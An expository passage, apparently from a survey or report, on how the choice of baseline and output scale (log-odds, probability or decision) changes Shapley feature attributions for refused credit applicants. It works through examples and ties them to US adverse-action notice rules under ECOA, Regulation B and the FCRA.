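Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured the effect of the baseline on simulated credit-bureau records. They wrote the formula for default, so they knew every applicant's true risk. Each record had six groups of features: revolving credit (balance, limit and utilization), delinquency, age of the credit file, recent credit seeking, instalment debt and public records. Hidden factors such as financial stress made the groups correlated. They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records per run. In each run they trained a gradient-boosted model on 100,000 records, set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest fifth, and explained the log-odds of 400 refused applicants.

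They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, all within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff. In one version, they picked the 50 at random from this band. In the other, they picked the 50 most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted the two records into the same final branch. In both versions, they calculated exact single-baseline attributions and averaged them over the 50 people. They treated each group of features as a single item.

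Replacing the random references with the similar ones changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. The median rank correlation between an applicant's two sets of attributions was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. To check how much the model affected the leading reason, Sudjianto and Burakov kept the random references and replaced the fitted model with the true formula. The leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants (91.8% to 94.2% over the five runs). Refitting the model with two other boosting packages left the leading reason unchanged for 94% to 97%. The fitted model predicted default almost as well as the true formula, so a poorly fitted one might have changed more rankings.

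Aggregate figures hide much of this instability because individual changes partly cancel out. Delinquency was the top factor for 57% of applicants with random references and 51% with similar ones, while the share for revolving credit rose from 26% to 33%. The top factor changed from delinquency to revolving credit for 11% of applicants and in the opposite direction for 5%.

This probably happens for the reason given in the row for similar approvals, which is that a feature the applicant shares with the references drops out of the explanation. Applicants whose leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit had on average 1.22 accounts at least 30 days past due, compared with 0.61 for their random references and 1.02 for their similar references. Their utilization was 59%, compared with 53% for the random references and 38% for the similar ones, so the similar references were further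 from the applicants on that feature.

Sudjianto and Burakov picked one applicant because the change was largest, so the case is not typical. This person had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random references also averaged 53% utilization, but only 54% of them had any delinquency. Compared with them, delinquency contributed +1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. The similar references all had a delinquency and averaged 27% utilization. Compared with them, delinquency contributed only +0.61 and revolving credit +1.14. The total to be explained was almost identical, 1.76 and 1.75, so checking whether the attributions add up would not reveal the change.

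The 32% applies to one simulated population, and some of the changes may be close calls that another random draw of 50 references would also have reversed. But both sets of references came from the same narrow band above the cutoff. Moving from all applicants to near-cutoff approvals is a bigger change and could easily alter more rankings. A real lender may also have fewer people to choose from. When Sudjianto and Burakov applied the method to a public file of about 9,400 home-equity borrowers, the band contained only 45 to 76 records.

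The main reasons for a decision sometimes stay the same when the comparison group changes. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) examined a model of LendingClub loans that gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 and the borrower's address 0.03, while the contributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to zero. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, recent accounts contributed 0.11 and address 0.04, and the other three features contributed between 0.02 and 0.03 each. The two leading reasons were the same, but someone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would have concluded that credit score and income played no part.

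### The reply that every explanation is a contrast

Merrick and Taly don't consider this dependence on the baseline a defect. They cite psychological research which finds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the A− essays are better references than all the essays together. An attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each member, so every such ranking involves a comparison, whether or not the firm mentions it. On this view, the two rankings from the linear model are correct answers to different questions. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed" and asks researchers to report their assumptions instead.

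This is a good answer to the objection that the numbers are arbitrary, because once a firm has named its reference group, anyone with access to the model and the data can repeat the calculation. It is weaker when the group is large and mixed, because an average over many contrasts may describe none of them. Merrick and Taly found this themselves with a census income model that gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low score. Averaged over all the references, marital status contributed the most, at −0.10, and education contributed only −0.01. When they sorted the references into five clusters, capital gains contributed −0.70 in a cluster with 4% of the references, and education contributed −0.47 in another with 2%. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out in the average. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a small average attribution, although it was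 the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

Kumar and colleagues object that the average output may be an outcome nobody would expect. In the hiring example, it is strange to ask why an applicant scored 92 rather than the average of 95, because no applicant scores 95. They also argue that attributions don't tell applicants what to change, even when the reference is a desirable outcome. This is true even of the linear model, which has no interactions. When the applicant is compared with people who just passed, the late payments are the leading reason for the refusal. Yet clearing both would leave the applicant at log-odds of −0.8, a 31% probability of default, and the lender would still refuse. Cutting utilization to 15% would be enough for approval by itself.

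There is a little evidence on whether people find contrastive attributions clearer. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions, one of which filled in absent values only from records with a chosen model output, which is close to what Merrick and Taly recommend. The odds that reviewers rated this version as clear were 32% below average. This may be only weak evidence against the psychological argument, which assumes that people know which comparison the attributions use. The reviewers probably couldn't tell, because the displays differed only in the attributions themselves.

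### Does an audit question pick out one contrast?

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references. In an audit, the firm has usually chosen them already. The defence therefore works best if the auditor's question determines which references the firm should have used.

Asking why a lender refused an applicant only partly settles which baseline to use. The question is why the lender did not approve them, which seems to rule out a baseline that includes other refused applicants. The other baselines in the table remain, and they give different results. Barocas and colleagues explain why the question is unlikely to narrow the choice further. Comparing an applicant with a group average identifies the features on which they fall furthest short, which helps justify the decision. Comparing them with the cutoff identifies near misses, which is useful guidance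 for next time, but an applicant who hears only about these may never learn what counted most heavily against them. Barocas and colleagues see no natural way to choose between the two, and US credit rules mention comparisons both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score. Even a rule that specified the second group would leave room for disagreement, because both sets of references in Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment fit that description.

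This freedom matters because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, firms that can choose what to disclose may do so in their own interest. A lender that preferred not to mention a feature could compare each applicant with approved people who have the same value for it. The feature's attribution would shrink towards zero, the remaining attributions would still add up to the full gap, and the lender could truthfully say that it had used comparable applicants.

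A baseline is easier to choose when the question is about discrimination, because the question already specifies the groups to compare. An auditor of a hiring system might use the privileged group as the baseline.

An auditor can check whether a model uses only the features its owner has documented even if no single contrast is correct. Under the marginal and single-baseline value functions, an unused feature gets an attribution of zero, and Merrick and Taly proved that this holds for every possible baseline. So if a lender says its model ignores postcodes, one non-zero attribution for postcode in an exact calculation disproves this. But a zero doesn't prove that a feature is unused. The late payments got a zero against similar approvals even though each one adds a full unit to the log-odds, and the example of the applicant with a licence showed that positive and negative effects can cancel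 out. An auditor looking for hidden use of a feature should therefore try several references whose values for that feature differ from the applicant's.

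## Log-odds, probability or decision as the quantity explained

A firm that has chosen its value function and baseline must also choose an output scale, the quantity that the attributions divide among the features. The first refused applicant has high utilization (A), a short credit history (B) and a recent delinquency (C). For this applicant, the lender could divide a rise in log-odds from −6 to 1, a rise in the probability of default from 0.25% to 73%, or a change from approval to refusal. The table gives the output for each group of features on all three scales, with the model and reference profile unchanged. In the decision columns, 1 means refusal.

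| Features known | Log-odds | Probability | Refuse above 3% | Refuse above 10% | Refuse above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | −6 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C alone | −3 | 4.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, or B and C | −3 | 4.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | −2 | 11.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley formula turns these columns into five sets of attributions:

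| Quantity explained | Utilization (A) | Credit history (B) | Delinquency (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.234 |
| Decision, refusal above 3% | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Decision, refusal above 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Decision, refusal above 50% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The delinquency ranks first on log-odds and last, by a small margin, on probability. Its share of the decision depends on the cutoff. At a 3% cutoff, the delinquency alone is enough for refusal. At 10%, utilization and credit history together are enough, and the delinquency never changes the decision. At 50%, the lender refuses only when all three are present, so they share the refusal equally.

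*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives a similar example. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, all three features equal 1, and the system acts on any score of at least 1. The attributions are 6, 6 and 10 for the score but 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the decision. The third feature gets 0 for the decision because it raises the score only when one of the others is present, and either of those is enough to bring the score to 1.

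### When a change of scale can reorder features

Subtracting one feature's attribution from another's cancels much of the Shapley formula and leaves

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The sum covers every group S that contains neither feature, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each bracket compares the output when i is added to S with the output when j is added instead. The outputs with no features known and with all features known do not appear in the sum. With a single baseline, the order of the features therefore depends only on profiles that mix the applicant's values with the reference's.

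With three features there are two such comparisons, each with weight 1/2. When B is unknown, C gives log-odds of −3 and A gives −6, so C is higher by 3. When B is known, A gives −2 and C gives −3, so A is higher by 1. On the log-odds scale, C's attribution is therefore higher by (3 − 1)/2 = 1. On the probability scale, the 3-unit difference in C's favor is 4.5 percentage points, because default is very unlikely at those log-odds. The 1-unit difference in A's favor is 7.2 points, so A's attribution is higher by about 1.3 points.

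A positive linear rescaling, which replaces v with a + bv for some b above 0, multiplies every bracket in the formula by b, so it can't change any ranking, whatever the model or value function. A lender that reports risk as 100 plus 20 times the log-odds will get the same order as one that reports the log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov point out a practical exception. Recalibrating a model this way leaves the leading reason unchanged if the references stay the same, but they drew their references from a band of fixed width in log-odds, so recalibration could bring different people into the band.

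Probability always rises with log-odds, though not linearly. If the log-odds are additive and there is only one baseline profile, this is enough to preserve the signed order of the features, which puts the most adverse first. The Shapley values of features i and j are ordered by comparing pairs of profiles that differ only in whether they include i's contribution or j's. The larger contribution gives the higher log-odds in every pair, and converting to probability can't reverse that. The same argument, applied to profiles with and without a single feature, shows that no attribution changes sign. The decision scale has only two values, so it can produce ties and zeros, but it can't reverse the order either. A lender that uses logistic regression and one baseline profile can therefore list adverse factors in the same order on all three scales, apart from ties.

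Unlike the signed order, the order of features by absolute size can change between log-odds and probability. For example, if the baseline has log-odds of 0 and three features contribute +2, +2 and −2.1, their attributions on the probability scale are 0.336, 0.336 and −0.303. The third feature, which is favourable, has the largest absolute attribution on log-odds and the smallest on probability. Switching scales could therefore change a chart of the "most important features" without changing the list of adverse factors.

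Interactions can also change the signed order, as they did for A and C, but they don't always. If one feature has the higher value in every comparison in the sum, it stays ahead of the other under any increasing transformation of v. If each feature has the higher value in some comparisons, the order can change, because the new scale may give more weight to the comparisons that favor the lower-ranked feature.

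### Averaging over several references

With more than one reference, the signed order can change even when the log-odds are additive. The two-feature lending model has log-odds of −4 + 0.04 × utilization + late payments, and its applicant has 80% utilization and two late payments. Compare this applicant with two approved profiles, neither with a late payment, one at 0% utilization and the other at 55%:

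| Reference | Utilization, log-odds | Late payments, log-odds | Utilization, probability | Late payments, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% utilization | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.471 | 0.280 |
| 55% utilization | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.193 | 0.433 |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.332 | 0.357 |

On both scales, utilization has the larger attribution against the first reference and late payments have the larger attribution against the second. On log-odds, utilization's lead of 1.2 against the first reference is bigger than late payments' lead against the second. On probability, late payments have the bigger lead, 0.240 compared with 0.191 for utilization. Averaging over the two references therefore ranks utilization first on log-odds and late payments first on probability.

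*How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a notebook in the SHAP documentation, has a more extreme case. The model's log-odds are 1 if feature A is above 0, plus 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The notebook explains a record with both features at 0, using 500 random records as the baseline. On log-odds, A's attribution is −0.506 and B's is −6.0. On probability, A's is −0.113 and B's is only −0.027.

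The attribution of −6.0 comes from the 30 of the 500 records that had a B above 1.5. Each had log-odds at least 100 higher than the record being explained, so the average difference is large even though such records are rare. On the probability scale, an increase of 100 in log-odds can raise a probability of 0.5 by at most 0.5. The model has no interactions, so this reversal comes entirely from averaging over a varied baseline. A credit model could behave similarly if it had a rare feature with a very large weight, such as a recent bankruptcy.

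### Why the spread of a feature matters

Kumar and Chandran's *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) is an early and fairly complete account of these disagreements. They studied logistic regression and probit regression, a similar model that uses the normal curve to convert a weighted sum into a probability. They assumed two independent, normally distributed features. Independence makes the marginal and conditional value functions the same, which isolates the effect of scale.

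To simplify the formulas, they rescaled the features to have an average of 0 and a weight of 1. Let $\beta_0$ be the log-odds of someone with average values, $\sigma_2$ the standard deviation of the second feature, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. When only the first feature's value $x_1$ is known, the output on each scale is

$$v_{\text{log-odds}}=\beta_0+x_1,\qquad v_{\text{probability}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta_0+x_1}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sigma_2^2}}\right),\qquad v_{\text{decision}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta_0+x_1}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

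The cutoff here is a log-odds of 0. The constant λ is 1 for probit and 8/π for logistic regression, where the formula is a close approximation. With only two features, the difference between their attributions is the output when only the first is known minus the output when only the second is known, so these expressions determine which has the larger signed attribution. The standard deviation of the unknown feature appears in the expressions for probability and decision but not in the one for log-odds, where values above and below the average cancel out.

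Kumar and Chandran illustrate this with a bank that accepts applications when the predicted probability of a good outcome is above 50%. An applicant is 0.1 above average on both features, and both have the same weight, so each contributes 0.1 to the log-odds. The first feature varies widely between applicants and the second hardly varies. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, for example, their formulas attribute about 0.030 to the first feature and 0.020 to the second when explaining the probability, but 0.479 and 0.021 when explaining the decision. Someone who knows only the first value can be 98% sure that the bank will accept, because the second feature is very unlikely to cancel it, compared with 52% for someone who knows only the second.

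The sign of a contribution can change for the same reason, even in a model with one feature. Suppose half the people in the baseline have log-odds of default of −5 and half have −1. Their average log-odds are −3, but their average probability of default is 13.8%, because the riskier half have a probability of 27% and the safer half are close to zero. An applicant with log-odds of −2.5 has a 7.6% probability of default. The feature therefore contributes +0.5 on the log-odds scale, which counts against the applicant, and −0.062 on the probability scale, which counts in the applicant's favour. A lender that switched from log-odds to probability could drop this feature from its list of adverse factors.

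Kumar and Chandran then simulated a million cases for each of several spreads of the two features' contributions to the log-odds. When those contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the average log-odds were 1, the most important feature differed between the log-odds and probability scales in 5.5% of cases, and between log-odds and the decision in 10.8%. Signs differed more often, in 10.7% and 23.9% of cases respectively.

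With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, log-odds and probability almost always agreed, because the curve linking them is nearly straight over such a short range. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, probability and the decision almost always agreed, because nearly everyone had a probability close to 0 or 1. Real credit models lie between these extremes. The percentages are a poor guide to real models, which usually have many correlated features and a cutoff well below 50%.

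### Two ways to calculate log-odds attributions

A firm that says it explained the log-odds may still not have said how it averaged over the references, which affects the ranking. It could average the log-odds, or it could average the probabilities and then convert the result to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov prove (Proposition 2) that the two calculations generally give different attributions. In their example, two outcomes with log-odds of 0 and 4 are equally likely. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05.

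Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds can change which feature ranks first. For the applicant with two approved references, averaging the log-odds gave utilization 2.1 and late payments 2.0, so utilization ranked first. Averaging the probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives utilization 1.77 and late payments 1.88, so late payments rank first, even though the model, applicant and references are the same. This problem doesn't arise with the single-baseline value function, because it uses only one baseline profile and there is nothing to average.

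Sudjianto and Burakov show that Shapley values measure exactly how much a characteristic reveals about the risk of default if the model's probabilities are correct, the absent features follow their conditional distribution, and the averaging is done on the probability scale. Their attributions for refused applicants average log-odds over single baselines, so they do not meet the last two conditions. Sudjianto and Burakov treat these attributions as explanations of a difference in scores, not as measures of evidence about default.

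### How often rankings change on real data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often switching between log-odds, probability and the decision changes the ranking of features on real credit or hiring data. Recent work on the stability of SHAP rankings has instead repeated the calculation or retrained the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the SHAP calculation five times on each case. For a neural network trained on a German credit data set, with 100 randomly chosen background records, the five runs disagreed about the top feature for 8.1% of 198 test cases. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) retrained a model of credit card default 100 times and ranked its features by their total absolute attributions. The credit limit came first in 96 of the models and second in the other four, but one repayment-status feature took 25 different ranks,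 from 15th to 61st.

The closest measurement is an older comparison of attributions for the score with attributions for the decision. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, trained gradient-boosted models on home-equity credit lines, LendingClub loans and census incomes. They explained 1,000 cases, using the 100 nearest records with the opposite decision as the baseline for each. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two sets of attributions was 0.89. If there are no ties, that means the two sets ranked about one pair of features in 18 in opposite orders.

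This suggests that the two scales usually rank features similarly, but it doesn't show how often the leading feature changed. A one-in-18 chance of a swap for each pair could change few of the leading reasons or many, depending on where in the ranking the swaps occurred. A broader baseline might also produce more changes.

The correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.97 when Albini and colleagues changed the baseline records so that each differed from the applicant only in features that were all necessary for the opposite decision. When any one of these records is the baseline, all the features that differ get equal decision attributions, just as A, B and C each got 1/3 at the 50% cutoff. These features can therefore be ranked only by averaging over several records.

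### The case for log-odds

Many credit models combine their inputs on the log-odds scale. Nair and colleagues prefer this scale for explaining refusals because lenders typically fit their models on it and the models are likely to be simpler there. They note that their method also works on probabilities. In a model that is additive in log-odds, two applicants with the same utilization get the same log-odds contribution from it against a given baseline, whatever else is in their records.

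Log-odds also show differences that are hard to see in probabilities close to 0 or 1. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which points to an emergency. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the sign seems to matter very little on the probability scale.

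Delaunay tested this on language models that choose between fixed answers and return a probability for each. The test instructions contained hidden rules, such as giving a particular answer if either of two code words appeared. For these either-or rules, log-odds attributions recovered the interaction between the words in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 57% to 82% for probability attributions. The two scales did about equally well on rules that required both words. These were text models, but a credit application may also contain two serious problems that would each be enough for a refusal. On the probability scale, each could make the other look unimportant.

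Attributions in log-odds can be large for changes that make no practical difference. A feature that moves an applicant's log-odds of default from −8 to −6 gets the same attribution as one that moves them from −1 to 1, but the first change raises the probability of default by about 0.2 percentage points and the second raises it by 46.

### The case for probability

Probability is the better match for questions about risk and price. If a lender would recover nothing after a default, an increase from 1% to 2% adds $100 to the expected loss on a $10,000 loan, and so does an increase from 20% to 21%. On log-odds, the first increase is more than ten times as large as the second. SHAP's notebook gives a similar example, in which going from 98% to 99.99% takes far more evidence than going from 50% to 60%, but the second change matters more to someone who cares about percentage points.

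Probabilities are also easier to understand than log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who receive the same explanation, that one more unit of a feature adds 1.61 to the log-odds. Alice's risk would rise from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 63%, so only Bob would cross a 50% threshold for high risk. In the paper's study with 36 participants, skilled people could not reliably use the weights of small logistic models to work out what the models would do.

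Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the logistic curve with a straight line between 0 and 1, so that each weight converts directly into a change in probability. Between those limits, the line rescales the log-odds linearly, so attributions are in probability units but keep their log-odds ranking. On public credit and bankruptcy data sets, the change made models only slightly worse at separating good risks from bad, and somewhat less well calibrated. However, the line reaches 0 at log-odds of about −2.6, where the logistic probability is still 7%. In the example with A, B and C, it would therefore assign zero risk to both the reference profile, at −6, and the delinquency-only profile, at −3.

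True probability attributions are less simple than log-odds attributions because a feature's share depends on the applicant's other values, even when the model is additive in log-odds. Two people with the same utilization can therefore get different contributions from it. This may be hard to explain to customers, although it correctly reflects how much the feature changed each person's risk.

### The case for the decision

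An applicant receives an approval or a refusal, not a change in log-odds. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that explaining a prediction differs from explaining a decision, since a feature can have a large effect on the prediction and none on the decision. Kumar and Chandran likewise recommend decision attributions when a bank uses a model to accept or reject applications, and probability attributions when it uses the same model to estimate default risk.

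Decision attributions have a clear meaning when there is one baseline profile. Albini and colleagues explain that the features can be treated as voters, with each attribution being the share of possible orders in which that feature casts the deciding vote. In their example, a model gives a positive decision if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both 3 and 4. The attributions for features 1 to 4 are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Feature 1 gets the most because a positive decision requires it. A fifth feature that differs from the baseline but doesn't affect the decision gets 0.

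The decision scale also works when a lender accepts a high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, or when a firm combines several models to estimate expected profit. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a value function that is 1 when a changed profile leads to the same decision and 0 otherwise. This function also covers decisions with more than two outcomes, so an employer that sorts candidates into three tiers could use it to explain why someone was placed in the lowest. It can't cover the judgement of a loan officer or recruiter who consults the score but makes the final decision, unless someone can say what that person would have decided about each changed profile.

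However, a yes-or-no output discards a lot of information. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare a system that acts if either of two features is present with one that acts only if both are. When both features are present, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both systems. Yet reversing the decision requires changing both features in the first system and only one of them in the second. In another of their cases, a feature gets 0 through cancellation, as the licence did earlier, even though changing it alone would reverse the decision.

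Their LendingClub case study used a logistic regression to simulate a lender that refuses anyone with a default probability above 23%, and calculated SHAP attributions for the decision itself. Loan amount ranked first for all four refusals shown. For one of them, a request for $28,000, replacing the loan amount with the average would have been enough for approval. Five other changes would also have been enough, including setting both income and length of credit history to their averages. The ranking did not show any of these alternatives.

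Decision attributions also jump at the cutoff, as Kumar and Chandran point out. When a tiny change in an applicant's record turns approval into refusal, every feature's attribution rises by 1/n, where n is the number of features. With two features, each gains 1/2. Because the rise is equal, the order of the signed attributions stays the same, but negative attributions can become positive. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cutoff could therefore receive very different attributions.

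Moving the cutoff, by contrast, can reorder the features, because it changes which mixed profiles the lender would refuse. If the lender in the first example raised its cutoff from 3% to 10%, the delinquency's share of the refusal would fall from two-thirds to zero, although the model and the applicant's record had not changed. This is appropriate if the applicant wants to know what determined the decision under the policy in force that day. But a supervisor comparing refusals from before and after the change could easily mistake the shift in attributions for a change in the model.

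## Reasons given to refused credit applicants in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Two federal laws apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and, since amendments in 1976, has given refused applicants a right to a statement of reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers decisions that rely on credit reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, spells out the ECOA duties in Regulation B and in an official interpretation of it.

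### What an adverse action notice must contain

Under the ECOA provision in the U.S. Code, a statement of reasons must give the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant about a refusal. This adverse action notice must either state the reasons or explain that the applicant has 60 days to request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

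The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB doesn't require a set number of reasons, though it thinks a list of more than four is unlikely to help.

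The ban on naming unscored factors restricts the choice of value function. Conditional attributions can credit a feature the model doesn't use, as they did with sex in the hiring example. A lender that listed the top-ranked features from conditional attributions in its notices could therefore name a factor it never scored. Exact marginal and single-baseline attributions give zero credit to any feature the model doesn't use.

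Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but doesn't require them to rank those reasons. If a lender names four factors, their order doesn't matter. The finding that a new comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of simulated applicants is therefore somewhat less important for these notices. That simulation had six groups of features, so any two lists of four would share at least two. If a lender names only one or two reasons, no overlap is guaranteed, and a new comparison group could change every reason in the notice.

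A feature ranking also explains only the model. Many lenders combine a score with an underwriter's judgement, and the reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but an underwriter refuses them, the reasons must relate to what the underwriter reviewed, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the underwriter then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants because of a factor such as bankruptcy, and they must name that factor. SHAP would miss a bankruptcy rule applied outside the model, whatever baseline the lender chose.

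### A second list, in order of importance

The FCRA also requires another list when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a credit report. The lender must disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* requires these factors to be listed in order of importance "based on their effect on the credit score", and limits them to four, plus the number of credit inquiries if that was a key factor.

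This list ranks the key factors, and the law specifies that they explain the credit score. An attribution of the lender's decision would be unsuitable here because it explains the refusal instead of the score. The CFPB adds that disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA. The score often comes from a credit bureau, while the lender may also have considered information the bureau lacks, such as income. The definition of a credit score seems wide enough to include scores from some lenders' own models, since it covers numbers from statistical tools that lenders use to predict default. It excludes automated mortgage ratings that also consider factors such as the down payment.

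The statute doesn't specify what the "effect" of a factor is measured against. For the applicant with 80% utilization and two late payments, utilization ranked first in the comparison with all applicants, but late payments ranked first in the comparison with people who just passed. Both rankings are by effect on the score. A lender that gets a list wrong escapes liability under this part of the FCRA if it can show that it maintained reasonable procedures to ensure compliance.

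### Two methods the CFPB accepts

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 in the official interpretation describes how a lender may select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can name the factors on which the refused applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing mark. It can instead compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of these methods.

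The comment fits a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for utilization, people near the passing mark average 22 and all applicants average 31. The shortfall is 12 points by one method and 21 by the other. If $g_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for factor j, and X is a person drawn from the comparison group, the shortfall is

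$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X_j)\bigr]-g_j(x_j)$$

Apart from the sign, this is the marginal Shapley attribution with that group as the baseline. A lender with an additive model can therefore use Shapley values to explain the score, with either comparison group, and follow the CFPB's example exactly. The top factors can depend on which group the lender chooses, so the same refusal can have two lawful lists of principal reasons.

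The comment also doesn't define "slightly above", and it allows the lender to calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it. A lender could therefore compare this year's applicants with averages from several years ago. The comment doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it made.

The comment is much harder to apply when features interact, as they often do in gradient-boosted models. Utilization then has no score of its own, because its effect depends on the rest of the record. The lender can't calculate either of the CFPB's examples directly, so it is unclear what its results should be substantially similar to. Shapley values match the CFPB's method on a scorecard, so the lender could argue that they are the natural extension, but at least two simpler methods match it too. One adds a single adverse factor to the reference profile and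 measures how much the risk rises. Another corrects a single factor in the applicant's record and measures how much the risk falls.

The methods separate as soon as two factors have a joint effect. Suppose a pair of factors adds 4 to the log-odds of default, either because the model needs both to be adverse or because one is enough, and the applicant has both:

| Method | Credit to each factor if both are needed | Credit to each factor if either is enough |
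|---|---|---|
| Add the factor to the reference profile | 0 | 4 |
| Correct the factor in the applicant's record | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 |

Agreement on scorecards can't decide between these methods, and the comment offers no other test.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. In May 2025 the agency announced a broad withdrawal of guidance (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that the withdrawal included both circulars.

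The withdrawal removed the agency's clearest statement that lenders using complex models must still give reasons, but that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain. The official interpretation, including the comment on selecting reasons, also remains in place.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The changes mainly concern discrimination and include removing the "effects test" for disparate impact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rule did not change the notice requirements, and the CFPB's guide to the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices among the topics covered.

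States can add their own requirements. The original version of Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, such as lending and hiring, would have required firms to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. It would also have required them to disclose how, and how much, the AI system contributed to the decision, which goes further than Regulation B. An amended version takes effect in January 2027, so audits of later decisions in Colorado will need to use the amended text.

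### How the Wells Fargo method picks reasons

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed one of the most fully described methods for turning Shapley values into a notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Upstart, Fiddler and H2O.ai have described tools for the same purpose, but Shanklin and colleagues found less detail about how those tools work.

The lender trains a model that predicts the probability of default, and sets a cutoff. For each refused applicant, it picks an approved reference profile and calculates the difference between their predicted log-odds of default. It groups closely related features, such as several measures of late payment. It then uses single-baseline Shapley values to divide the difference among the groups, and the groups with the largest adverse shares become the principal reasons.

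For a model with two features and an interaction, $f=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_{12}x_1x_2$, the share of the first feature is

$$E_1=(x_1^D-x_1^A)\,(b_1+b_{12}m_2)$$

Here D marks the declined applicant, A marks the approved reference, and $m_2$ is the average of their values for the second feature. The method calculates the effect of changing the first feature with the second held at $m_2$. In the real application, changing the first feature to $x_1^A$ would leave the second at $x_2^D$. The resulting fall in the log-odds would therefore differ from the figure in the ranking by $\tfrac12 b_{12}(x_1^D-x_1^A)(x_2^D-x_2^A)$, which is half of the joint effect.

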